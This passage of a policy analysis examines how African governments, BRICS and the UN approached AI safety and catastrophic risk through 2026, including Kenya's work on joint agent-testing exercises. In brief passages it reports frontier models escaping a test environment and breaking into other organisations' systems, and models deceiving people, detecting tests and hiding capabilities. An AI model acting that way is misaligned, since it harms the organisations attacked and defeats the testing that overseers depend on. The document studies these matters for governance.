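Only 11 of the 41 African countries assessed in the Global Index on Responsible AI (26.8%) showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Only Kenya had evidence of all three of government policies, government actions and work outside government. The data end in November 2023, before the African Union's strategy and several national ones, so the figure is now out of date. A project to make a medical chatbot more accurate would count as activity, so the figure also does not show how many countries were working on catastrophic risk.

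The white paper has a five-point plan:

- base AI governance on human rights, especially those of the people most exposed to harm;
- set up an African AI safety institute;
- teach the public about AI and its risks;
- build early warning systems for AI-driven threats, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages;
- hold an annual AU forum on AI safety and security.

The proposed institute bears most directly on catastrophic risk. Segun and colleagues want it to study large-scale risks, test African models, and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. The forum could also help, because it would address cross-border threats and negotiate with AI companies on behalf of the whole continent. The early warning system would detect deepfakes and disinformation, which can be deadly where ethnic tensions are high, but it would not show whether a model could help someone make a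 weapon.

Under a heading on "loss of control", the paper discusses the risk that armed groups, which have attacked military bases in Nigeria and Mali, might seize weapons that use AI. This differs from the loss of control that ministers discussed in Seoul. The paper also warns that jihadist groups use openly available models for propaganda and could use them to hide their identities. It does not address whether such groups could use the same models to make biological or chemical weapons. That question would connect African security concerns directly with the Bletchley agenda, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once a group has downloaded it.

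### Kenya in the international network

Kenya helped found the international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, and it is still the only African member. At the launch, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, linked safety to development, saying that shared approaches to safety should make the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations", according to Kenya News Agency. The network dropped "safety" from its name a year later and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

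In the 2025 joint language test, Kenyan staff judged the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the models often mixed Kiswahili with English and sometimes misunderstood the prompt. Some answers included a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

Kenya had a larger role in the next exercise, in July 2025, which tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, covering phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools the agents needed. An agent passed a malicious task if it refused outright and failed if it carried out even part of the harm.

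The organisers described fraud and data leaks as "common risks", and they were more interested in improving test methods than in judging the models. Kenya's tasks were therefore only loosely related to catastrophic risk. The cybersecurity half of the exercise, which Britain led and Kenya helped analyse, was more closely related to it.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each of the ten members did in the network's three published exercises. It distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure (computing power, data, funding and access to models). Kenya gained some authority over design but none over infrastructure. Singapore ran the models on Kenya's fraud tasks, and everyone scored the results by Singapore's rules. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise without leading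 it, and Kenya was the only one of the four with no record of running a model.

Poverty does not fully explain why there is no record of Kenya running models in the exercises, because there is no record of Canada doing so either. The documents also do not show whether Kenya wanted to. AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The arrangement gave the Kenyans little control over the scoring system, although they were well placed to notice such errors in Kiswahili.

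Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, including Kenya's work in two of these exercises. African researchers were highly independent in only two projects, a Ugandan speech-recognition project and a South African language benchmark, where they controlled both the design and the resources. Control and independence are linked partly by definition, since Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The Ugandan project's main study needed only about 20 hours of GPU time, so useful independent testing can require little computing power, though neither project tested for dangerous capabilities.

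One recommendation is that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Kenya could start from a reasonable position because its institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, though it apparently has no computing power of its own. Timing would remain a problem, because the catastrophic-risk norm depends on testing before release, and none of the twelve projects had documented access to a commercial model before its release. Under present arrangements, an African evaluator who found a dangerous flaw would probably find it after the company had put the model on sale.

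## The BRICS declarations on AI

Some African governments also take positions on AI through BRICS, a group of emerging powers named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The group later admitted Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Al Jazeera lists these ten members in a report quoted in *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026), while CADE's *BRICS Leaders Agree on Joint Approach to Technology, Finance, and Global Challenges* (2025) counts eleven. The eleventh is probably Saudi Arabia, whose status has been unclear since BRICS invited it in 2023.

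BRICS works by consensus, so one member can block a text. Its members have found AI easier to agree on than the Iran war, which divided their foreign ministers in May 2026. The ministers could not agree on a joint statement, so India issued a chair's statement instead.

China is both a frontier AI power and, by its own description, a developing country. The May statement recognised China's announcement that it would not seek new special treatment as a developing country in World Trade Organization talks, but President Xi Jinping still speaks of China as part of the Global South. BRICS texts on AI have China's agreement, while the United States, the other leading AI power, has no part in drafting them. They are therefore good evidence of what development-first governments will sign when the United States is not involved in the negotiations.

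### The Rio statement of July 2025

Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025, and at the Rio de Janeiro summit that July the leaders adopted a separate text on AI, the BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence. It sets out guidelines for members to apply through their own laws or international frameworks. These cover only non-military uses of AI, so they exclude autonomous weapons.

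The BRICS leaders wanted to put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and to avoid fragmented or duplicate efforts "at all costs". They warned that a growing number of separate initiatives could widen a "legitimacy gap". They did not name any initiatives, but the description fits small groups such as the network of safety institutes.

The BRICS leaders also insisted on digital sovereignty, meaning each country's right to write its own AI rules and build its own industry. This was compatible with a strong UN role because they did not propose giving the UN power to overrule national law, inspect laboratories or enforce limits. They were mainly concerned with who takes part in decisions about AI.

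The leaders declared that every country has the right to benefit from AI, develop it and use it. They called for easier access to AI technology and its "critical components", which presumably include the advanced chips whose export the United States restricts. They also wanted fewer financial barriers to research, and technical standards that do not shut smaller companies and poorer countries out of the market.

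The BRICS declarations gave two reasons for encouraging open-source AI: it helps countries build up their own research, and it allows outsiders to examine and audit a system. The second is a safety argument, but how much outsiders can audit depends on what the developer releases. Open source in the strict sense includes the code and data used in training, whereas most Chinese models described as open source are only open-weight. A laboratory in Addis Ababa can run such a model, test it and adapt it to Amharic, but cannot check what data the developer used to train it.

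### Risk and AGI in the Rio statement

The word "risk" appears ten times in the Rio statement but not once in the declaration of the AI Impact Summit seven months later, which India, China and Brazil also endorsed. The Rio text is longer, and word counts are a crude measure, but these governments were evidently willing to discuss risk. This makes it more likely that the February declaration omitted the word to suit the United States, whose delegation attacked "risk-focused obsessions" at the summit.

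Most of the risks in the Rio statement concern bias, jobs, disinformation and the misuse of cultural heritage. The leaders promised to address "both immediate and long-term risks", but did not specify the long-term ones. Their examples of misuse are fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation, with no mention of biological or chemical weapons. They called for independent audits, but only to check for unfair bias. They came closest to discussing loss of control when they called for humans to keep ultimate authority over AI.

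The BRICS leaders wanted a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They warned that a few actors might control AGI, which would worsen inequality and create new forms of dependence. They also hoped that it would speed up growth in developing economies.

The BRICS leaders described the danger that too few actors will have AGI, but not the danger that someone will use it to make a pathogen or that nobody will be able to control it. The omission matters because spreading AGI more widely would address the first danger but could make the second worse. A government could reasonably worry about both, and India and Indonesia had acknowledged the second a year earlier, when they joined the Seoul ministerial statement.

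### What changed by September 2026

India chaired BRICS in 2026 and hosted its summit in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September. This time the leaders dealt with AI in their general declaration. People's Daily Online's summary of the New Delhi Declaration (2026), written by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reduces the main AI passage to three points. The first is that AI offers huge opportunities for growth and sustainable development. The second is that using it for growth and social welfare is essential to a fair and prosperous future, especially in the Global South. The third is that the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with its high-level meeting on governance, has contributed to international cooperation.

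MK, the columnist in The Pioneer who wanted India to support a pause, wrote that the full declaration also acknowledged AI's risks and called for safety and security as well as access, digital skills and cooperation. He complained that safety was one item in a list.

The AI passage also moved to a different chapter in 2026. In BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), the paragraph on AI is in the chapter on reforming global governance and puts the UN at the core of AI governance. The corresponding chapter of the 2026 declaration, which The Beijing News (2026) published in Chinese, does not mention AI. The AI passage is now in the chapter on economic growth, near passages on undersea cables and digital networks.

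India may simply have arranged the declaration differently, since global health made the same move from one chapter to the other. The Rio statement also still stands. In May 2026 the foreign ministers reaffirmed their support for carrying it out, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). The leaders had less reason to write another long statement on AI, having agreed one the year before and met for a whole summit on the subject in February. But they did not add a threshold, a test or a duty to stop, even though AI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into other organisations' systems in the 14 months between the two summits.

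### Xi's open-source community

Xi made two AI proposals in New Delhi. On the first day he suggested an initiative on using AI for "new industrialisation", according to Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026). On the second he offered to lead the creation of a BRICS open-source AI community. Xinhua's *Highlights of Xi's remarks on BRICS cooperation* (2026) reports that China would support cooperation on developing and using large language models, and would run seminars and training courses.

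This was the first of five proposals. Raj (2026), in *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push*, lists the others as a partnership of special economic zones, a cloud platform for the digital economy, help with smart factories, and an alliance to train engineers. The headline of Euronews' report (2026) refers to an "open-source AI zone", which seems to combine two of these proposals. The five proposals would give Chinese companies a part in much of what a developing country needs to use AI, from the model to the factory and the people who maintain it.

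The timing was good. The American export order on Anthropic's two best models in June had already led India to ask Washington for assurances about access. The Hindi daily Jagran (2026) presented Xi's offer as an answer to President Trump's restrictions. Open-weight models do solve part of the problem, because neither Beijing nor the developer can switch off a copy that an Indian hospital already has on its own computers. (The same feature means that nobody can recall a dangerous model.)

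They do not solve all of it, because the hospital would still need chips and would depend on the developer's willingness to release the next version. That willingness was already in some doubt, as *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing was considering curbs on Chinese models at the time. Xi's proposal, as Xinhua reported it, also had no budget, timetable or plan to test models for dangerous capabilities before sharing them.

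### China's claim to speak for developing countries

China has made its case to developing countries since at least October 2023, when it published its *Global AI Governance Initiative* two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative proposed giving development and security equal weight and preventing risks jointly. It also called on countries that supply AI abroad to respect the sovereignty and obey the laws of the countries that receive it. That principle would appeal to a government worried about American technology companies, though it applies equally to Chinese ones.

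Chinese wording has since appeared in BRICS texts. The BRICS leaders' 2026 declaration, issued under India's chairmanship, repeated the initiative's slogan "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". In September 2025 the foreign ministers wanted AI "for good and for all", according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). China had used the same phrase in the title of its 2024 plan to train people in developing countries. Other members can agree to a slogan without committing to much, so this is weak evidence that they accept Chinese leadership, but it suggests that Chinese diplomats put effort into the drafting.

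China's most ambitious proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, less than three weeks after BRICS leaders in Rio had warned against duplicate governance efforts. Chinese officials describe it as a complement to the UN, but creating a new body is hard to reconcile with strictly avoiding duplication.

The other BRICS members do not seem to have endorsed the organisation in New Delhi. Xinhua's summary of the declaration reports the leaders' praise for China's tariff cuts for Africa and its biodiversity fund, but does not mention the organisation. A state news agency is unlikely to have left out an endorsement of a project its government cared about so much.

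*Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang et al., 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, identifies three needs behind cooperation: development, a stronger voice in the world, and security. Security here means escaping developed countries' control of technology and their monopoly on rules. A BRICS government could therefore sincerely endorse "AI security" with export controls in mind, while a reader in London would assume the term referred to bioweapons.

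### The missing pause

MK criticized BRICS for discussing how societies could adopt AI while the people building the most powerful systems were calling its development reckless. The criticism is partly unfair because the negotiators could not have responded to Dario Amodei's call to slow down, which he published on 12 September, the date of the BRICS declaration.

However, they had known about the Hugging Face break-in since July. MK also cites a Reuters report, published the day before the summit, that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, two months before the break-in. More time did not obviously change the priorities. When members of BRICS parliaments met in New Delhi in late October, they again backed equitable access for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

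Another possible explanation is the consensus rule. China has the most advanced AI companies in BRICS, so a call for restraint would apply mainly to China, which could veto it. China might not use its veto, given that its own standards body now favours studying norms on catastrophic risk. But Chinese leaders would have little reason to accept limits in a forum that cannot bind their American competitors. Washington and Beijing would have to reach an agreement first or at the same time, which is probably why MK wanted India to open talks with both instead of seeking another paragraph in a summit text.

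MK himself raised the main objection from a developing country's point of view, that a pause could "freeze the existing hierarchy". That depends on what the pause stops. If governments banned training models more capable than the best existing ones, Indian developers, who are well below that line, could keep improving and their models would catch up, though American companies would keep their existing customers and revenue. But if governments capped everyone's computing power at its current level, or licensed only companies that could afford large safety teams, developers who are now behind would remain so.

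The Trump administration fears the opposite, that a pause would let China catch up, and the same pause could hardly have both effects. MK's plan, in which dangerous capabilities trigger more tests or a temporary halt, resembles the first kind and so should worry Washington more than Delhi. He would combine it with wider access, publicly funded computing and AI in local languages. This answers much of the objection but makes the bargain harder to strike, because frontier companies would have to slow down and somebody would have to pay for the access.

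### Where India, China and Brazil differ

India and China agree on much of the declarations' wording. Both want access to AI, national control over regulation and a larger voice for developing countries. Narendra Modi's appeal to the group at the Rio summit to balance innovation with governance, reported in IANS's *PM Modi urges BRICS to collectively pursue responsible use of AI*, is one that Chinese officials could also make.

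China's and India's interests differ much more. China has models to supply, whereas India wants to build its own and sell them to some of the same countries. An Indian ministry that ran on Chinese models would replace one foreign dependence with another, on a country with which India has a border dispute. India has also joined the American-led Pax Silica. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) describes India's aim as a path between Washington and Beijing. On the day Xi made his open-source offer, Jagran reported that India had not yet responded.

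The two governments also compete for credit. In May the foreign ministers congratulated India on its AI summit and acknowledged the Shanghai conference. Xinhua's summary of the September declaration mentions only Shanghai, though the leaders may well have praised both.

Even their shared support for the UN means different things to different members. China has a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council, and India has neither. In the 2026 declaration, China and Russia supported Brazil and India's wish to play "a greater role" there, as they had in earlier years, but did not promise them permanent seats.

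China has addressed catastrophic risk more fully than India in its published documents. Its standards body has written in some detail about loss of control and weapons, perhaps because Chinese companies might build systems that pose these risks. India has more to gain from restraint by others, since an accident would harm it too even though it is not among the leaders in AI, but Indian officials have not made this argument.

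Brazil's own position is harder to establish because the best evidence is the Rio statement, which every other member also had to accept. But the chair writes the first draft, and several parts of the statement seem to reflect Brazil's priorities. The leaders wanted fair payment for people whose copyrighted work AI companies use, protection for workers' dignity, and rules against unfair competition. They also treated disinformation as a threat to public institutions. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate had passed a bill that classifies AI systems by risk and requires payment for copyrighted training material. The Brazilian chairmanship's website, BRICS Brasil, emphasised each country's freedom to make its own rules and to protect citizens from AI's risks.

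Brazil thus seems more willing to restrain technology companies by law than India was before it began planning an AI law in 2026. Unlike China, it has no frontier models to promote. But the restraints it favours concern rights, work and market power. Brazil signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not join the Seoul ministerial statement, in which governments discussed weapons and models that evade control. A UN-centred system suits Brazil because it has no frontier developer to give it influence over the thresholds companies set for themselves, while in the General Assembly its vote equals China's.

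## The United Nations talks on AI governance

Brazil is one of many developing countries that prefer the United Nations, where all 193 member states have a seat, to the smaller groups that have shaped most AI agreements. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a group of experts called the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, examined seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. The report found that 118 member states had taken part in none of them and only seven had taken part in all.

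The figure of seven is weak evidence of exclusion, because one of the initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, which only its seven rich member democracies could have joined. The figure of 118 is better evidence, but it does not include India, Brazil or Kenya, which had all signed at Bletchley. The argument about exclusion is strongest for smaller states that appear on none of the lists.

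General Assembly resolutions on AI do not bind governments or companies, and nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China. The other 191 member states can help set international expectations for those developers but cannot force them to comply.

### From two resolutions to a regular forum

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. Two months later, leaders at the AI Seoul Summit said in the Seoul Declaration that the resolution had solidified a global understanding that AI needs safeguards. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, institutions and equipment to use and govern AI.

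That September, member states agreed to the Global Digital Compact, committing to close the AI divide between and within countries and to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Resolution 79/325 set up both. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

Under the resolution, governments are to use the Dialogue to discuss cooperation "with a view to" helping AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI comes first in the resolution's list of themes, but the mandate closely fits the development-first position because it treats safety as part of a larger aim of development.

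This process excludes military uses of AI. The American-led resolution covers only non-military AI, and Guterres said the Dialogue was about "civilian AI", while warning that the same models and chips had already reached the battlefield. This leaves out some catastrophic risks, such as AI in the command of nuclear weapons, but governments can still discuss loss of control over AI, or a terrorist using a commercial model to make a pathogen.

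### The scientific panel's warning

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. Guterres later said that 111 of them had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That cannot be literally right, because it would leave only 52 that had, and more than 100 countries had joined the working groups for the New Delhi summit. He may have meant a narrower set of talks, like the advisory body's seven initiatives.

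The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report on the opening morning. The panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions and serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*.

In an interview just before the meeting, Bengio warned that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026).

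He told the delegates that no known technical method guarantees that AI will follow human instructions or laws, according to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. He said tests had shown that frontier models could deceive people, recognise when they were being tested and hide their capabilities. Hidden capabilities are a problem for the catastrophic-risk norm because it relies on tests.

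Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the committee behind India's AI guidelines, presented the panel's findings on security. He listed loss of control and deception by AI among the ways systems fail to behave as intended, and called the problem unsolved. He said it is particularly acute in the Global South, where a shortage of local data makes it hard to predict how a model will fail. In June he had objected to starting a conversation about basic health care by raising a tiny probability of extinction. The two positions are compatible, but in Geneva he combined frontier risk and the Global South's concerns in one argument.

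Ressa similarly used three examples. A translation system had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A frontier model had found a flaw that people had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and nobody could guarantee that only defenders would use such an ability. A 14-year-old boy had died after months of conversation with a chatbot that never directed him to help.

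She also explained that the members had to reach consensus, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), reports that the panel made no policy recommendations because its co-chairs thought these would politicise the evidence. The panel could therefore tell governments that tests were becoming unreliable, but could not advise them on how to respond.

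### What governments asked for

The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The result covers rich and poor governments together and does not show how close the ranking was. But the speeches in Geneva leave little doubt that capacity-building was a priority for most developing countries.

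Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, and called AI "first and foremost a development issue". The group's four priorities were permanent capacity-building, voluntary funding to pay for it, a Dialogue that leads to practical action, and better coordination among UN bodies. None concerned dangerous models. The South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up, likewise asked for financing and measurable progress.

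Several governments nonetheless raised safety, usually by asking who bears the risk. Kenya's digital minister warned that Global South countries would remain consumers of technology they had not shaped while "bearing risks and harms they did not create". He wanted countries to agree on a common safety baseline without having to adopt identical rules. Cambodia's minister proposed that countries work together to monitor incidents so that they could learn from each other's failures. Zambia, speaking for a group of states that promotes capacity-building, asked countries to share safety test data and risk-assessment tools.

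The prime minister of Eswatini, a small kingdom in southern Africa, went furthest. He said that AI systems must not regulate themselves or determine their own growth "outside clear human authority", and that voluntary principles were not enough. He wanted rules that outsiders could audit and remedies that people could use, which is more than the Seoul commitments provide.

India sent Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, who wanted AI governance to preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse (The Tribune, *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse*). This language is broad, but the declaration India had negotiated five months earlier does not mention misuse.

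Guterres supported the requests for money. He said private investment in AI infrastructure totaled almost half a trillion dollars in the previous year and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison. He promised proposals for a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power.

The UN could also make better use of its existing AI initiatives. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the second day, officials describe 623 AI initiatives across 66 UN bodies, only 87 of which involve more than one body. AI tools and research products were far more common than training, although many governments had requested training.

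### Civil society's different complaint

Campaign groups from the Global South took a somewhat different position from their governments. Three days before the meeting, two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement arguing that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". According to the summary in APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, the coalitions blamed a few American and Chinese corporations for taking labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South while its people had no say.

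Governments mostly wanted a larger place in the AI economy, and some used their speeches to seek investors. Kazakhstan described plans for a gigawatt of computing capacity, and Uzbekistan invited companies to build data centres. The coalitions wanted to change how that economy works, and called for an end to "AI extractivism", action against corporate impunity, fairer rules on data and publicly owned computing power for the world.

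They also wanted to apply a principle from climate negotiations, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share a duty, but those that contributed most to the problem and have the most resources do more. The coalitions were seeking economic justice, but the principle also suits catastrophic risk. It would place the heaviest duties on the states and companies that build frontier models, in line with the Bletchley Declaration. It would also give poorer countries a reason to support strict rules, since most of the burden would fall on others.

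### A summary, and two powers with other plans

Governments did not negotiate a declaration in Geneva. The two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, instead wrote a summary of where views seemed to converge. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas:

- AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access;
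- the need for investment to close divides in computing power, data and skills;
- human rights, particularly the protection of children;
- international cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it.

None of the four mentions frontier models or catastrophic harm, although the panel had warned about both in the same hall. The list does go beyond the simplest development-first position. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* highlights the shift from access to AI to the capacity to develop, shape and govern it. A country that can govern AI can also test it, so some of the money spent on capacity would help with safety.

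The United States took part only at the working level. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Michael Kratsios, who heads that office, had rejected global governance of AI outright in New Delhi. By attending, the Americans kept a voice in the talks without accepting that the UN should lead them. China sent its industry minister, who called the UN the main channel for global AI governance.

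The United States and China were also building their own groups. Less than two weeks before Geneva, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Later in July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Few African countries and no Western ones took part.

Developing countries can take part in more than one of these forums. El Salvador co-chaired the UN Dialogue, where its vice president said the country had just joined the American-led Pax Silica.

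### Jaishankar and Guterres

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Guterres told the leaders that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", the Jamaica Gleaner reported.

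India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, chaired a meeting of Global South ministers in New York that week. He said AI must not create new divides and urged the countries to cooperate more closely as geopolitical tensions rose, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). Ten days after Dario Amodei's call to slow down, the danger Jaishankar stressed was still unequal access.

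At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres directly addressed the developers' warnings and called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted member states to develop it within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, along with help for countries that could not afford to implement them. He also wanted developers to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

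Independent evaluation would go beyond the Seoul commitments. But Guterres did not propose a threshold at which a company must stop, and Gill said the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries would use it to build their own safety systems. To examine an unreleased model, an evaluator would still need the company's consent or a national law in a country with jurisdiction over the company.

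Gill began his case for the framework with the gap in capacity between rich and poor countries. He cited World Bank figures showing that rich countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A model built in California can help attackers anywhere, and the poorest countries are least able to respond.

According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, called safety and inclusion inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people. She agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted governments to have, as a condition of sale, a "kill switch" to cut off a supplier's models in an emergency.

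The Indian official S. Krishnan had complained in June about abrupt cutoffs by the United States. Mottley wanted the buyer to control the switch, which would protect a country from a faulty system without letting the supplier cut off its access. The switch could stop a model running in Barbadian hospitals or ministries but not an agent that attacked the bank from a server abroad, so the demand for compensation may matter more.

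The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, calls for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of computing power and, according to Mottley, support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

That initiative came from Europe. The leaders of Finland and Norway had issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it. A Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, said the Bridgetown summit had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

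French president Emmanuel Macron wanted companies to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they could enter a market, which would give voluntary rules some force. Brad Smith of Microsoft acknowledged that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also wanted it to spread faster, especially in the Global South.

### Whether catastrophic risk gained ground

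Catastrophic risk gained attention at the UN in 2026 but led to no commitments. Delegations from 163 countries heard that nobody can guarantee control of advanced AI, and the secretary-general set a deadline for common safety measures. But no UN text requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities or to withhold it. The ministers who met in Seoul in 2024, a much smaller group, had at least planned to define shared thresholds.

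Scientists and UN officials did most to press the issue, and the wider membership probably did not cause the increase in attention. Much of the momentum came after Geneva, when the public learned that models had broken into real organisations and developers themselves asked for a slower pace. Guterres had already called for common baselines for frontier systems in July, but his audience was more worried by November.

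The UN's wider membership is also not enough to explain why the Geneva summary leaves out catastrophic risk. The New Delhi Declaration, which the United States and Britain both endorsed, leaves it out too. Eswatini and Barbados, which have no frontier AI industry to protect, asked for enforceable rules and compensation that the Bletchley and Seoul governments had never agreed to.

Getting governments to agree on a text will be harder. Guterres could issue his call without any government's approval, but the framework will need the agreement of many, including the American government, which says it rejects global governance of AI. Tanner and colleagues report that policy experts at a July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. Guterres leaves office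 at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is the last that the General Assembly has authorised so far.

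## Why these governments doubt frontier-risk priorities

The framework that António Guterres wants will need support from governments that have mostly put development first. Their officials seldom explain their reasoning in full, so some of it has to come from speeches, summit texts and remarks to reporters. Five arguments recur:

- poor countries have more urgent uses for their money and officials;
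- the dangers of frontier AI are speculative;
- other countries wrote the rules;
- those rules could keep latecomers behind;
- the people who urge caution are racing ahead themselves.

Only the second is about whether frontier AI is dangerous.

### Scarce money and officials

A government with a small budget and few trained officials can work on one problem only by taking money and staff from another. Poverty, disease and the misuse of existing AI systems hurt people now, whereas a frontier AI catastrophe may never happen, and a poor country could do little to prevent one. Such a government should therefore deal with present needs first.

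The Group of 77 took roughly this position in Geneva when it called AI a development issue above all. Balaraman Ravindran made a similar argument when he objected to starting a conversation about basic health care with extinction risk. Iluobe and Selvan quote a more extreme version from the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who said that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while it lacks electricity. Taken literally, his position would rule out national AI strategies as well as AI safety.

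One view is that AI safety is a luxury good, which economists define as something people spend a larger share of their income on as they grow richer. Countries would then turn to AI safety once they have met basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan see some merit in this idea, but they argue that the AI risks that matter most to African countries are already present, including disinformation, the misuse of surveillance and growing dependence on foreign technology. They also argue that politics partly creates the trade-off between safety and opportunity, because large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as priorities.

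The first objection is strong against a government that ignores disinformation, but it is a much weaker argument for prioritizing catastrophic risk. If deepfakes are already doing harm, a ministry with three AI specialists has good reason to assign all three to deepfakes, as the priority argument recommends. The second objection explains how governments came to neglect safety, but it doesn't show that their priorities are wrong, because an opinion a minister got from a lobbyist may still be correct.

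If safety is a luxury good, richer countries should pay more attention to it. Iluobe and Selvan's scores for national strategies allow a rough test of this idea. Egypt's strategy scored low, while those of Rwanda and Ethiopia, which are much poorer per person, scored medium-high. Thirteen strategies are too few to be conclusive, but income doesn't seem to determine how much attention a country pays to safety.

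A better objection to the argument from scarcity is that the catastrophic-risk norm has required very little of poor countries. Governments that signed the Seoul ministerial statement spent some officials' time on it, while the expensive duties, such as testing models and withholding dangerous ones, fell on companies. Scarcity is a good reason for Zambia not to build a laboratory for testing frontier models, but it doesn't justify leaving risk out of a summit declaration.

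Abungu and colleagues compare the belief that highly capable AI will be crucial for development with the older argument that a low-carbon transition would hinder growth. The older argument seems stronger insofar as cutting emissions may require a country to give up cheap coal. If a Californian company has to test its next model before release, a clinic in Lusaka may get the model later but otherwise loses little.

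Frontier-risk work still takes up officials' limited time. In a small ministry, the person who reads a long draft on capability thresholds may also be writing the data protection law, and every new network or summit adds to their work. Iluobe and Selvan call the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial", which seems right about what governments sign but too strong about how they use their staff.

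### How speculative the dangers are

The second argument is that governments should prioritize harms that have already happened or can be reliably predicted. Nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control, or can say how likely that is, so on this view governments can leave the problem for later. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission put the argument briefly before the New Delhi summit, when he said that the worst had not come true.

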